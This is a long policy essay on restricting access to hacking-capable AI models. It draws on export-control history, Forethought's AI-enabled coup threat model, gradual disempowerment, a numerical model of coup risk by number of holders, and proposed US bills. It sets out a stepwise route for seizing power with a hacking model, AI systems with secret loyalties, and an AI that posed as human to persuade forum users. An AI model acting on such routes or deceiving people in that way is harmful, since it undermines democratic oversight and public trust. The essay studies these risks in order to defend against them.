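Export controls on tools for breaking into computers are a closer precedent for controls on hacking models than encryption is. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 41 countries that coordinate their export rules for arms and dual-use goods, agreed to such controls in December 2013, after researchers found that European companies such as Gamma and Hacking Team were selling spyware to repressive governments, which used it against dissidents and journalists.

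The agreement defined "intrusion software" as software designed to evade a device's monitoring or defeat its protections, and then to take or change data or make a program run an outsider's instructions. It controlled the systems for creating, delivering and commanding such software, and the technology for developing it. It did not control the software itself, because victims would then have violated export controls by taking their infected laptops abroad.

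Security researchers objected most strongly to the control on technology. A researcher who finds a flaw often proves it by writing an exploit, then explains to the software's maker how the exploit works. That explanation could count as technology for developing intrusion software. Under the version the US Commerce Department proposed in May 2015, a company would have needed a licence to send such details to any country except Canada. Explaining them to a foreign colleague in the same American office could also have counted as an export. Google said it might need tens of thousands of licences. That autumn, HP could not be sure of complying with Japan's version of the rules, so it withdrew from a contest in Tokyo where researchers demonstrate flaws in phones for the makers to fix.

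The Commerce Department shelved its proposal, and American officials went back to Wassenaar to renegotiate. In December 2017 the members exempted technology that people exchange to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to attacks. They also narrowed the control on software that commands intrusions and clarified that it did not cover ordinary updates. The United States' own rules took effect in March 2022. They include a broad exception for security work, but it does not cover many sales to governments the United States distrusts.

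The original drafters had described what the tools do, but attackers' and testers' tools do much the same things. The revision worked better because it was based on what people used the technology for. Anthropic's tiers do something similar by approving specific kinds of work, such as incident response or authorised testing. A company can also monitor how customers use a model on its own servers, whereas customs officers can't monitor the use of exported software. Restriction by purpose is therefore more practical for closed models than it was for spyware, but it is no more practical for open-weight models.

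The Wassenaar export controls are a less encouraging precedent. Italy gave Hacking Team a general export licence in 2015 and revoked it only the next year, after a leak of the company's files had exposed its customers. Israel, which is not a member but largely follows the group's lists, approved NSO's sales of Pegasus to governments that used it on journalists. Governments that wanted the trade to continue could grant the licences. The controls burdened researchers, who had no government sponsoring them, more than the companies that had prompted the rules.

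The corrections also took more than eight years, from the 2013 agreement to the American rules that put a corrected version into effect. Spyware changed a good deal over those years, but the basic technique remained recognisable. Controls on AI would need correcting much faster, because open-weight models catch up within months.

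## Exclusive access and the seizure of power

Voters, courts and legislatures can correct a bad export rule or an unfair access programme, even if it takes years, as long as they keep their own power. Some researchers worry that exclusive access to advanced AI could let a few people take that power away. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar made the fullest case for this worry in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report published in April 2025 by Forethought, a research institute that studies AI strategy. They think heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI companies are the most likely to attempt a coup, and that even established democracies are at risk.

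### Why coups have needed many people

In the August 2025 AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson distinguishes military coups from executive coups, in which a head of state removes the checks on his own power one by one, as happened in Venezuela. He takes his account of military coups from the political scientist Naunihal Singh. Soldiers do not want to fight one another, so each tries to end up on the winning side. The plotters therefore try to convince everyone that they have already won. They capture a radio station and announce that the generals support them, or they gather the commanders and declare that everyone in the room has agreed, expecting nobody to object. A tenth of the army can succeed this way even if most soldiers prefer the old government, because no soldier knows what the others think.

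Both kinds of coup depend on human helpers, who may refuse an order or tell a journalist about it. Forethought names three risk factors that could remove this protection. An AI workforce could be openly loyal to one leader, like robot soldiers programmed to obey the president. AI systems could have secret loyalties, appearing to serve an institution while working for someone else. And a few people could have exclusive access to AI that excels at hacking, strategy, persuasion and weapons design. Exclusive access is the risk that access programmes affect most directly, and it could be dangerous sooner than loyal AI, which is dangerous only after armies or governments come to rely on it.

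### How access could become exclusive

The argument starts from AI that surpasses top human experts in the fields that matter for seizing power. Developers could run millions of copies of it at once, day and night.

Next, the number of leading developers shrinks. Training costs rise until few companies can pay them, or a government merges the companies into one national project for security. A company that automates its own research might also pull away from the rest. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that if growth keeps accelerating, a small lead becomes proportionally larger even when everyone is on the same path. Suppose one company follows another's path six months behind. If capabilities double every year, the leader is always 1.4 times as capable. If each doubling takes half as long as the one before, starting at twelve months, the leader is 1.4 times as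 capable after its first doubling and 4.8 times after its fourth. Open-weight models could therefore stay four to seven months behind the best closed ones while falling much further behind in capability.

Access then narrows inside the leading company or project. Managers keep the most dangerous AI abilities from the public and most employees, but a chief executive or a president may be able to demand unmonitored access to them. Once AI does the research, the company no longer needs the hundreds of researchers who used to have access. The few people who still have it could also conceal how good their models are, since in 2025 no law made companies disclose what their internal models could do.

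In the last step, those people use the AI to take power, and nobody else has AI good enough to stop them. They might hack an army's autonomous weapons, disabling some and commanding the rest. They might design and build weapons in automated factories, with no workers to raise the alarm. Or they might use the AI to find legal loopholes and plan each political move against the courts and the opposition.

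Davidson is less confident about this last step than about the danger as a whole, and told AXRP that it was "a lot less clear" whether a head of state could seize power through exclusive access alone. The most obvious way to use such access would be to put loyal AI into the army and the government, then rely on it. AI companies have exclusive access by default, but their leaders would have to hide any loyalties they built in. An army would also run on hundreds of different systems that military engineers inspect, and a chief executive could not be sure that a secretly loyal AI was loyal to him. Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, a figure he called "very made up".

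### How close AI has come

In 2025 Forethought described the AI it had in mind as far beyond existing systems. Since then, AI has probably come closest to that level in hacking. In a test, Mythos Preview could take over an undefended company network, though Mythos 5 later failed on the hardest of three better-protected networks.

There is less evidence on persuasion. Davidson recalled an experiment in which University of Zurich researchers had AI argue with people on a Reddit forum, where it was apparently about as persuasive as the top 1% of human users. The AI posed as human, against the forum's rules, and the interviewer expected the study would never be published. Davidson thought AI would become good at strategic planning later than at persuasion. A developer can train a model to program by automatically checking whether its programs work, but there is no comparable check for a plan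 to win over a parliament.

The assumption about physical work is the furthest from being met. No country has replaced its soldiers with robots, so nobody can yet stage a coup by hacking them. The danger in the full argument may be some years away, but Forethought wants safeguards in place before the AI arrives, because after that its owners might be able to block them.

### Why plotters would want defensive AI

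A government usually learns of a plot because somebody talks or because its intelligence service reads the plotters' messages. Plotters with the best model for finding security flaws could repair their own phones and servers until nobody else could get in. They could also use the model to find flaws in the systems of parliament, the election authority and the army. They could then read their opponents' plans and threaten to shut down those systems without fearing the same in return.

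Detecting a plot also takes AI about as good as the plotters'. Forethought warns that auditors may miss a secret loyalty because their own models are weaker than the audited company's. An intelligence agency could miss intruders in army networks for the same reason. If one developer's models had designed most of the army's systems, those systems might also share flaws, and finding a few flaws could give an attacker access to many systems.

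Someone who already governs gains even more from this advantage. A president who is dismantling the courts' independence already has the state's money and police, and mostly needs to prevent leaks and anticipate resistance. Secure systems help prevent leaks, and the AI that agencies use to analyze purchased records helps anticipate resistance.

### What Mythos and Glasswing changed

A month after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the essay *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos?* applied Forethought's argument to it. The essay's main claim is that such a model reduces the number of people needed to cause serious disruption at a decisive moment. It describes a less dramatic route than an army of hacked robots:

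1. A small group gets early or privileged access to a model that is good at hacking.
2. The group finds weaknesses in politically important systems.
3. It disrupts those systems during an election, a succession or another crisis.
4. Institutions struggle to coordinate, and the public loses trust in them.
5. The group uses its connections in politics, the civil service or the security forces to claim authority.
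6. Defenders respond poorly because some of them have far better tools and information than others.

Mythos makes the first three steps more plausible, according to the essay. But most plots would fail at the later steps. A group that took down an election authority's computers on the night of the count would cause confusion, but it would still need officials and soldiers to obey it. A commenter on the essay who identified as a hacker said that people with ordinary tools can already break into important systems, and that the exploit rarely decides the outcome.

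Hacking would matter more if plotters used it to create the false consensus that Singh describes. Forethought suggests that someone could hack military communications to make it look as if the coup had already succeeded. The plotters would need no robots or superhuman AI, only officers who trust what is on their screens and have no quick way to check it.

Project Glasswing made several of these routes harder. Fixing a flaw in an operating system keeps out everyone who would have exploited it, including a rogue Anthropic employee. A year earlier, Forethought had similarly recommended using powerful hacking models to secure AI companies, governments and essential infrastructure before anyone released the models widely, with several people monitoring their use.

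Anthropic alone chose which organisations to protect first. The essay says the company behaved responsibly but criticises it for acting without agreed criteria or democratic accountability. An election authority left off the list would stay vulnerable for longer, and knowing that would help anyone planning to attack it. People plotting to seize power would also have a reason to pressure or infiltrate the company that draws up the list. The US government now helps to review Anthropic's top tier, which gives elected officials some say, but Forethought considers heads of state among the most likely plotters.

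The self-described hacker who commented on the essay also thought that secrecy was the danger. Plotters in Libya in 1969 benefited from controlling a radio station because it was a unique asset. The commenter argued that an unreleased Mythos was also a unique asset, so somebody in power would take control of it, its owner would use it to gain power, or it would stop being unique. The commenter also asked whether anyone checked that Glasswing's partners reported the flaws they found instead of keeping or selling them.

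The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) reaches a milder conclusion. It concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for the first model of its kind, but warns that less friendly companies could use the precedent to control who gets AI and what answers they receive. It favors spending the money and attention on patching instead. Mythos Preview is no longer unique, because anyone with the hardware can run Kimi K3.1 Pro. The radio station comparison now applies only to the newest models, each for some months, so a plotter gets a series of short opportunities instead of one long one.

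The first attempt to seize power may come outside the rich democracies. One commenter on the essay expected the countries most at risk to be those with weak state institutions, a few critical computer systems and poor civilian control of the army. Their governments would probably have no relationship with a leading developer, so they would be among the last to get help.

### Losing power without a coup

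Citizens could also lose power while elections continue and nobody breaks the law. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, describes economic forces that could cause this. Governments serve their citizens partly because healthy, educated people work and pay taxes. If AI did most of the work and a few AI companies paid most of the taxes, a government would have more reason to please the companies than the voters.

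*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes three ways a state depends on its people. It needs their taxes. It needs soldiers and police, who come from the population and may refuse to fire on it. It also needs people to write, interpret and enforce its laws, and they use their own judgement. AI could replace people in all three roles, each time for a sensible reason such as lower costs or competition with another country. Citizens would keep the vote but lose much of what makes a government listen to them between elections. States that live on oil revenue are a partial comparison, since many of them answer less to their citizens. Norway, though, has large oil revenues and is still a democracy, so strong institutions can survive when one of these forms of dependence weakens.

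People might resist if they understood what was happening, but 80,000 Hours suggests they might not understand. Companies and governments may keep their best AI secret, and events may move too fast for anyone without it to follow. People may also come to rely on AI advisers that subtly favour the companies that built them. Anthropic's short-lived hidden limit on Claude Fable 5 showed on a small scale how a company could do this without users noticing.

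80,000 Hours is mainly worried that a handful of people will end up making every important decision. Kulveit and colleagues think even those people could lose control, as companies and states hand more decisions to AI to keep up with rivals. Spreading access widely would help prevent a small group from ruling, but it would do much less about this competitive pressure, because a thousand companies with the same AI would each still have a reason to replace their workers.

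Both accounts depend on AI replacing most human labour, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that gradual scenarios generally assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Mass unemployment might interrupt that progress if angry voters made governments slow AI down while they still could. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that concentrated power does not by itself establish permanent disempowerment. Anyone who predicts it must explain how that power becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. Nobody has yet done this for the 2026 access programmes. Courts have ruled against the government over AI, companies have reversed unpopular policies within days, and users can switch to another developer.

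### Whether anyone's access is exclusive

About 200 organisations belonged to Glasswing by June, and by December individuals could apply for Mythos 5.2, so access was hardly exclusive in Forethought's sense. But someone plotting to seize power would worry less about how many organisations had access than about whether he could take it away. On June 12 the US government caused every customer to lose Fable 5 and Mythos 5 at once. Two hundred organisations that depend on one company's servers are a weak check on that company, or on a government that can give it orders, because either could cut them off in a crisis, when they most needed the model.

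A second AI developer would be a better check on a seizure of power than another hundred customers of the first. Davidson thinks two independent companies would provide much of the available protection. Each could examine the other's models for secret loyalties, and an army could let one company's system shut down robots controlled by the other's. These checks work well against a plot by one company but less well against a president with authority over both. Such a president might face more resistance from foreign developers and people running open-weight models.

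Public release also does little about the access of developers' own staff, which is the most exclusive of all. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April, its executives would still have had it for weeks beforehand, along with far more computing power than any customer. Earlier release would shorten their lead, which matters more if progress is accelerating. But to prevent misuse by insiders, a company needs controls that bind its own executives.

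### A few holders or many

Wide access gives more people the means to resist a seizure of power, but also to attempt one. Suppose each holder of a powerful model has an independent 1% chance of attempting a seizure over some period. With *n* holders, the chance of at least one attempt is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 2% for two holders and 87% for 200.

Suppose also that half of attempts succeed when there are two holders, so the chance of a successful seizure is about 1%. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État* reports a similar historical rate for coups, with nearly half of attempts succeeding. With 200 holders, the chance of a successful seizure stays below 1% only if rivals cut the success rate from 50% to under 1.15%.

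That calculation treats all attempts as one. With 200 holders there are two attempts on average, and if each has its own chance of success, the success rate per attempt must fall below 0.5%.

| Holders | Chance of at least one attempt | Success rate needed to match two holders, all attempts counted as one | Success rate needed, each attempt counted separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 50% | 50% |
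| 4 | 4% | 25% | 25% |
| 20 | 18% | 5.5% | 5% |
| 200 | 87% | 1.15% | 0.5% |

The last column hardly depends on the invented 1%. A hundred times as many holders means a hundred times as many attempts, so each attempt must be a hundred times less likely to succeed for the overall risk not to rise. If the number of holders goes from two to four, rivals only have to halve the success rate, which seems achievable. Cutting it a hundredfold, as 200 holders would require, is much harder.

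Evidence from armies supports part of this. Many rulers set up presidential guards or militarised police as rivals to the regular army. De Bruin compared countries over time in *Preventing Coups d'état* (2018) and found that such rivals make coup attempts less likely to succeed, mainly because they give some soldiers a reason to resist. But she told Hamilton College that these rival forces do not deter attempts and can provoke new ones. She adds in Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions* (2021) that they make a coup attempt more likely to turn into civil war. The model leaves out both risks, so its results are too favourable to wide access in this respect.

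People who try to seize power may mean well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that when several well-meaning people can each take a drastic step on their own judgement, somebody takes it more often than would be best. Among 200 holders of advanced defensive AI, the one who most overestimates the need to save the country may act, even if the other 199 think it would be a disaster.

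The model also assumes that holders decide independently. If they all respond to the same national crisis, their attempts to seize power will coincide, and the chance of at least one attempt will be well below 87%. Simultaneous attempts might keep any group from winning, but they would bring their own dangers.

Its least realistic assumption is that all holders are equally dangerous. A general has soldiers, and an AI company has data centres, but a hospital with Mythos has neither. Suppose the 198 extra holders are hospitals and water companies, each with a 0.001% chance of attempting a seizure. The chance of an attempt then rises only from 2% to 2.2%, so wide access is safer if these organisations cut the success rate from 50% to below about 46%. They could plausibly do that by keeping their services running and refusing to cooperate, especially if they warned one another of attacks, which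 the model also leaves out. Who gets access therefore matters far more than how many do. Giving organisations finished repairs instead of Mythos is safer still, because it protects them without improving their ability to attack.

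## Rules of access that would limit both dangers

Finished repairs protect a hospital without giving it a weapon, but someone still has to decide who may prompt the model itself. Outsiders have good reason to accept a restriction if it passes six tests:

1. Someone independent of the gatekeeper has shown that the model would give attackers abilities they cannot already get.
2. The criteria for access are public.
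3. A refused applicant gets reasons and can appeal to someone who did not make the decision.
4. The restriction expires on a set date unless the gatekeeper makes the case for it again.
5. Several independent organisations have the capability, including some that oversee the government.
6. Outsiders share the benefits, mainly through repairs to software they use.

### Why these tests

Outsiders give up access and get nothing in return if attackers already have the capability or insiders protect only themselves. Public criteria and appeals address Pettit's complaint that even a kindly master can interfere at will, since a gatekeeper that must follow known rules and defend its refusals can no longer exclude people at will. An end date matters because open-weight models catch up within about half a year, and those who benefit from a restriction are unlikely to notice when it is no longer needed.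 Having several holders guards against abuse of the model by the gatekeeper.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, a model's danger would depend partly on what attackers can get elsewhere. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a model's help with a cyber weapon counts as a catastrophic risk only if that help is "not otherwise publicly available" and contributes to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The June directive against Fable 5 would probably have failed this test if Anthropic was right that weaker models could do the same.

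One objection is that public criteria teach attackers how to apply. A gatekeeper can reduce this risk by publishing its requirements but not how it checks them, as banks do with fraud. Another objection is that a private company owes its customers no hearing. That is fair if the customer is a hobbyist or has another supplier, but much less so if the customer is a firm that would close without the model. A government should always meet the tests, because it can cut a customer off from every American supplier at once.

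The tests can also conflict because each new holder makes a leak somewhat more likely, so a handful of well-chosen holders is better than hundreds.

### Patches and alerts without the model

Since August 2026 Anthropic has been helping security companies build products that run Mythos 5 through an interface limited to a single task, so the customer cannot ask for an exploit. Anthropic and its partners monitor whether the model stays within that task. In Anthropic's own scanner, Claude Security, a person must approve every patch, and customers who want help installing one must use models they already have.

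The customer gives up the chance to investigate further, for example by testing whether an attack works, as Anthropic's researchers did with FreeBSD.

This design is the best of the five at preventing misuse, but it wouldn't prevent all of it. Claude Security is meant for code that the customer owns, yet anyone can copy an open-source program into a private repository. A criminal with a business account could submit a program that millions of people run and receive a list of its unpatched flaws. An open-weight model might then turn those flaws into exploits, as GLM-5.3 did with Firefox's published fixes. A supplier could compare submitted code with public projects and report any flaws found in matching code to the maintainers first.

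These products do much less to limit concentrated power. A newspaper that wants to examine the government's voting software doesn't own the code, and no supplier has to offer a product that would examine it. The developer still decides which tasks the model will do and for whom. Patches and alerts are a good default for clinics and small businesses, but some outsiders need to put their own questions to the model.

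### Verified access with an appeal

Anthropic's Defense Access and OpenAI's Daybreak Blue already let vetted users ask such questions. Vetting requires paperwork, reduces users' privacy and occasionally admits an attacker with a convincing front company. IAPS's *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access* recommends judging applicants on whether they can use a tool securely and on how much the security ecosystem or wider society depends on them. Both standards are sensible when places are scarce, but they favour large organisations unless the gatekeeper counts a newspaper or an election monitor as something society depends on.

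The main gap in these programmes is that refused applicants cannot appeal to an outside reviewer. Suppose 10,000 people apply, 100 of them attackers, and the developer refuses 10% of the honest applicants and admits 10% of the attackers. The developer then turns away 990 honest people and lets in 10 attackers. If everyone refused appealed to an independent reviewer with the same error rates, another 891 honest applicants and nine more attackers would get in.

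That trade-off is good for a tier that only lets users check suspected flaws, since the developer can watch the accounts and close them. It may be bad for a tier that lets users test transfers between banks, where one attacker could do enormous damage. Appeals for that tier could go to a small panel that hears evidence in private and has to be more certain before it overturns a refusal.

Developers could jointly fund a reviewer, as British financial firms fund the Financial Ombudsman Service, whose decisions bind a firm if the customer accepts them. The obvious risk is that the reviewer becomes too friendly with the companies that fund it. Publishing the number of appeals and how many succeed would make that easier to spot.

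### Delayed general release

A developer can also give defenders a new model first and release the same model to everyone else on a fixed date. This needs less judgement than vetting, because nobody has to apply after that date. OpenAI came close to this with GPT-5.6 in the summer, when the general release followed the preview by about two weeks, though nobody had fixed the date in advance.

A fixed delay keeps the public permanently behind, but only by a limited amount. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, cite a British government assessment that AI's cyber capabilities are doubling every four months. At that rate, the public would have 84% of the insiders' capability with a one-month delay and 35% with a six-month delay. If the doubling time fell to two months, a one-month delay would leave the public with 71%. A law that fixed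 the delay in months would therefore allow a wider gap if progress sped up.

Short delays do little for defenders. An organisation that halves its known flaws every three months would patch about 10% of them in two weeks. One that takes a year to halve them would patch less than 3%. So a short delay makes sense mainly when the public version has strong safeguards, as Fable 5 did, and attackers still cannot use the dangerous functions after its release. The delay also makes people who have nothing to do with security wait for the whole model.

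The design fails if officials can move the date in private. The Center for American Progress worries that a president could hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's, perhaps a competitor in which his family had invested. Requiring the same delay for every developer, and public reasons for any extension, would make such favours much harder.

### Guaranteed access for those who check the government

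Forethought recommends sharing powerful capabilities among several stakeholders. A law could do this by guaranteeing access for courts, legislatures, opposition parties, journalists and independent researchers. The gatekeeper could suspend any of them for a security breach but would have to justify the suspension at a prompt hearing. A government could then no longer give the newest model only to its own party before an election.

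Democracies already support their governments' opponents in other ways. Since 1975, British opposition parties have received public money for their parliamentary work under a formula based on the seats and votes they won. American presidents have offered intelligence briefings to the other main candidate since 1952, but only by custom. The British arrangement is the better precedent because it does not depend on the government's goodwill.

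Access alone would not help a judge without technical staff. Legislatures and courts would need a shared office of specialists, with funding that the executive could not withhold. Even then, the office might not last, because the legislature could stop funding it, as the US Congress did in 1995 with its own office for science, the Office of Technology Assessment.

The design could fail in three serious ways. Foreign intelligence services already target political parties, so a party's account could give them easy access to the model. A developer that also sells to the government would have a record of what journalists asked. Whoever decides who counts as a journalist or an independent researcher could admit friends and exclude critics. An independent host could run the model and seal the records unless a court ordered their release. The problem of defining a journalist is harder to solve,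 though a broad definition does less damage if the access carries little risk.

Most of these institutions do not need a model that can write exploits. A reporter reading a leaked archive mainly needs a good general model, and a party headquarters needs protection from intruders. Access to exploit-writing could go to one or two bodies, such as the legislature's auditors, who would use it to test government systems independently. Reserved places would matter far more if developers again held back whole models, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6.

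### A programme run by the government

Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt want the US government to lead. They think the companies' programmes focus too much on finding flaws with expensive models and too little on putting defences in place. Mythos costs roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller models, so using it for everything would waste money on tasks that cheaper models could handle.

Under their plan, the White House's cyber office and the National Security Council would lead a task force to decide which federal networks and essential services most need help. Officials would then negotiate agreements with developers that guarantee agencies, contractors and infrastructure operators access to current and future models. The government would also search for flaws in the software it has written for itself, which Glasswing's partners do not cover. For hospitals and utilities that can't stop their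 machines to install a patch, it would develop AI that recommends other protective measures.

The plan has advantages because a government has classified knowledge of who is attacking whom and can pay to protect a rural hospital that no security company finds profitable. But Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt want the intelligence agencies on the task force and want the NSA to co-lead automated test attacks. Those agencies have a reason to keep secret some of the flaws they find. The plan gives an organisation left off the list no way to appeal and reserves no place for a court or legislature. Of the five designs, it would help neglected defenders most, but it would also increase the president's power most.

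Some changes would reduce the second effect without losing much of the first. A civilian agency could choose the recipients, and a law could require officials to disclose flaws found through the programme unless the equities board voted otherwise. The government can also fund outsiders without a central list of favoured defenders. Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) describes a draft bill from June that would fund controlled access to frontier models for open-source maintainers, so that they could find and patch flaws. The bill would also have the Department of Homeland Security reach out to small and rural operators.

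### Resilience and openness instead

Some critics would rather focus on making society harder to hurt. The Stimson Center argues that Washington is pouring resources into controlling models while neglecting the systems those models could attack. It points out that the Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from CISA's budget for 2027. Its alternatives include faster patching and software that recognises intruders by their behaviour, even when nobody knows which flaw let them in. It also supports open models, which outsiders can inspect and countries can adapt cheaply to their needs.

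Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reach a similar view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread through society over decades, as electricity did. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether it will be used for marketing or fraud, so they would put most defences outside the model, for example in email filters. They think that limiting AI to a few organisations is hard to enforce and creates single points of failure.

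Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed "defensive acceleration" in *My techno-optimism* (2023). It means speeding up technologies that favour defenders whoever they are, such as secure hardware and software with mathematical proofs of correctness, so that nobody has to decide who deserves protection. In 2025 he also suggested a last-resort restriction, under which large AI chips would stop working unless several international bodies signed a permit each week. The permit would apply to every chip or none, so nobody could exempt favoured users.

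The usual reply is that hardening takes longer than the lead time allows. The slowest organisations would patch only about a quarter of their known flaws in five months. Narayanan and Kapoor's own argument supports this reply, because if organisations adopt AI slowly, they will adopt defensive AI slowly too, while attackers have no regulators to slow them down.

This reply justifies restricting access to gain time, but it also shows that the time gained is short. In June the Stimson Center predicted an openly available equivalent of Mythos within a year, and Kimi K3.1 Pro arrived after five months. Patching twice as fast helps as much as doubling the lead, and competitors can cut a longer restriction short, so funding repairs is safer than extending the restriction.

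Restricting access to a model and building resilience compete more for officials' attention than for money. Withholding a model loses the developer sales but uses little public money, and Glasswing did not require the government to cut CISA. A short restriction with a well-funded repair programme is therefore better than either alone. The critics' case is strongest when a restriction continues after the repairs have stalled.

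### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

None of the five designs covers the developers' own staff. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but may require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

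OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

METR has already criticised its host, Anthropic, saying in November that the company's August risk report had understated how much its AI research was accelerating. But Anthropic redacted METR's assessment, removing most of the evidence that METR found most informative because that evidence could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but readers have to take much of METR's conclusion on trust.

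Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. American bank examiners have legal powers and a bank cannot send them away, although they keep most of their findings confidential. METR can tell the public more, but it is there because Anthropic agreed. To guard against concentrated power, evaluators would also need to see which applicants the company refused and what its executives asked the newest models to do.

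*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) calls for a law requiring independent monitors at all such companies. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's SI Force has already given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

### Who decides under the bills in Congress

In early December 2026, Congress had three serious proposals to regulate frontier AI, and none was law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in who decides whether to block a model and in how clearly they specify who can reverse that decision.

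| Proposal | Status | Who decides | Who can overrule the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | House bill from July; Rep. Lori Trahan has since revised it | The Commerce Secretary may stop a model; licensed private organisations assess the largest developers | In the July version, an administrative hearing and then the federal courts in Washington |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff announced its introduction on December 3 | The government must approve an advanced model before release, with private organisations doing the verification | Courts, at least under the general law on agency decisions |
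| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies test models; the Commerce Secretary may block release | Courts, as above; the sponsors also promise due process |

The July version of FRONTIER has the most detailed limits on emergency power. The secretary could suspend a model for 45 days on a preliminary finding. A final order would require a written finding that the risk was imminent, and would expire after 90 days unless renewed with a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing at which the secretary would have to justify the order. The two periods total about four and a half months, close to the shortest recent lead over open-weight models.

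The June controls on Fable 5 lasted less than three weeks, so these expiry dates would not have ended them sooner. The written reasons and the hearing would have helped more. The bill would also have made its own procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model over imminent catastrophic risk. That should prevent officials from improvising with export controls for that purpose again, though they could try to claim a different purpose.

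The Foundation for American Innovation argues that private verification draws on the industry's expertise and leaves the Commerce Department to intervene only in emergencies. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* replies that no independent private market for such checks exists yet, so the government must provide them at first. Under FRONTIER, each of the largest developers would also hire its own verifier, and a verifier that wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticises the July bill for doing little to set up the office that would license the verifiers.

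MONITOR would turn the administration's informal practice into law. It would also make developers wait for a decision before releasing a model, whereas under FRONTIER they may release it unless someone stops them. An official who wanted to harm a company could do so by delaying the decision, so deadlines would matter as much as appeals.

Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three on safety. It would let the government limit how fast developers' capabilities grow and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It would also concentrate a lot of authority in one department, which would set the standards, test the models and block releases. The secretary's emergency powers would start almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months. For much of that time, the secretary could halt models without permanent standards in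 place.

States could provide a check on that department. The July version of FRONTIER would have stopped them from adding their own rules on transparency, auditing and incident reporting, but none of the three current proposals overrides stronger state laws. In the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), she calls SAFE "a floor – not a ceiling". The July version of FRONTIER would also have let state attorneys general receive incident reports and sue developers. A state official from the opposing party could then see evidence of a danger that the federal government preferred to ignore.

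The Center for American Progress wants Congress to be able to override a restriction. Under the July version of FRONTIER, Congress only receives each order and a report twice a year. Since a Supreme Court ruling in 1983, Congress has been able to cancel an executive decision only by passing a law, which the president can veto. A restriction that lapsed unless Congress voted to extend it would avoid this problem, because a president could not keep it going alone.

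All three proposals mainly cover whether a developer may release a model, and much less who may use one that stays restricted. FRONTIER's July version gives the developer a hearing but provides no comparable process for a hospital or small testing firm that the developer turns away. Congress could add an appeal for customers when it returns to the subject. It will need new bills anyway, because those that have not passed lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3.
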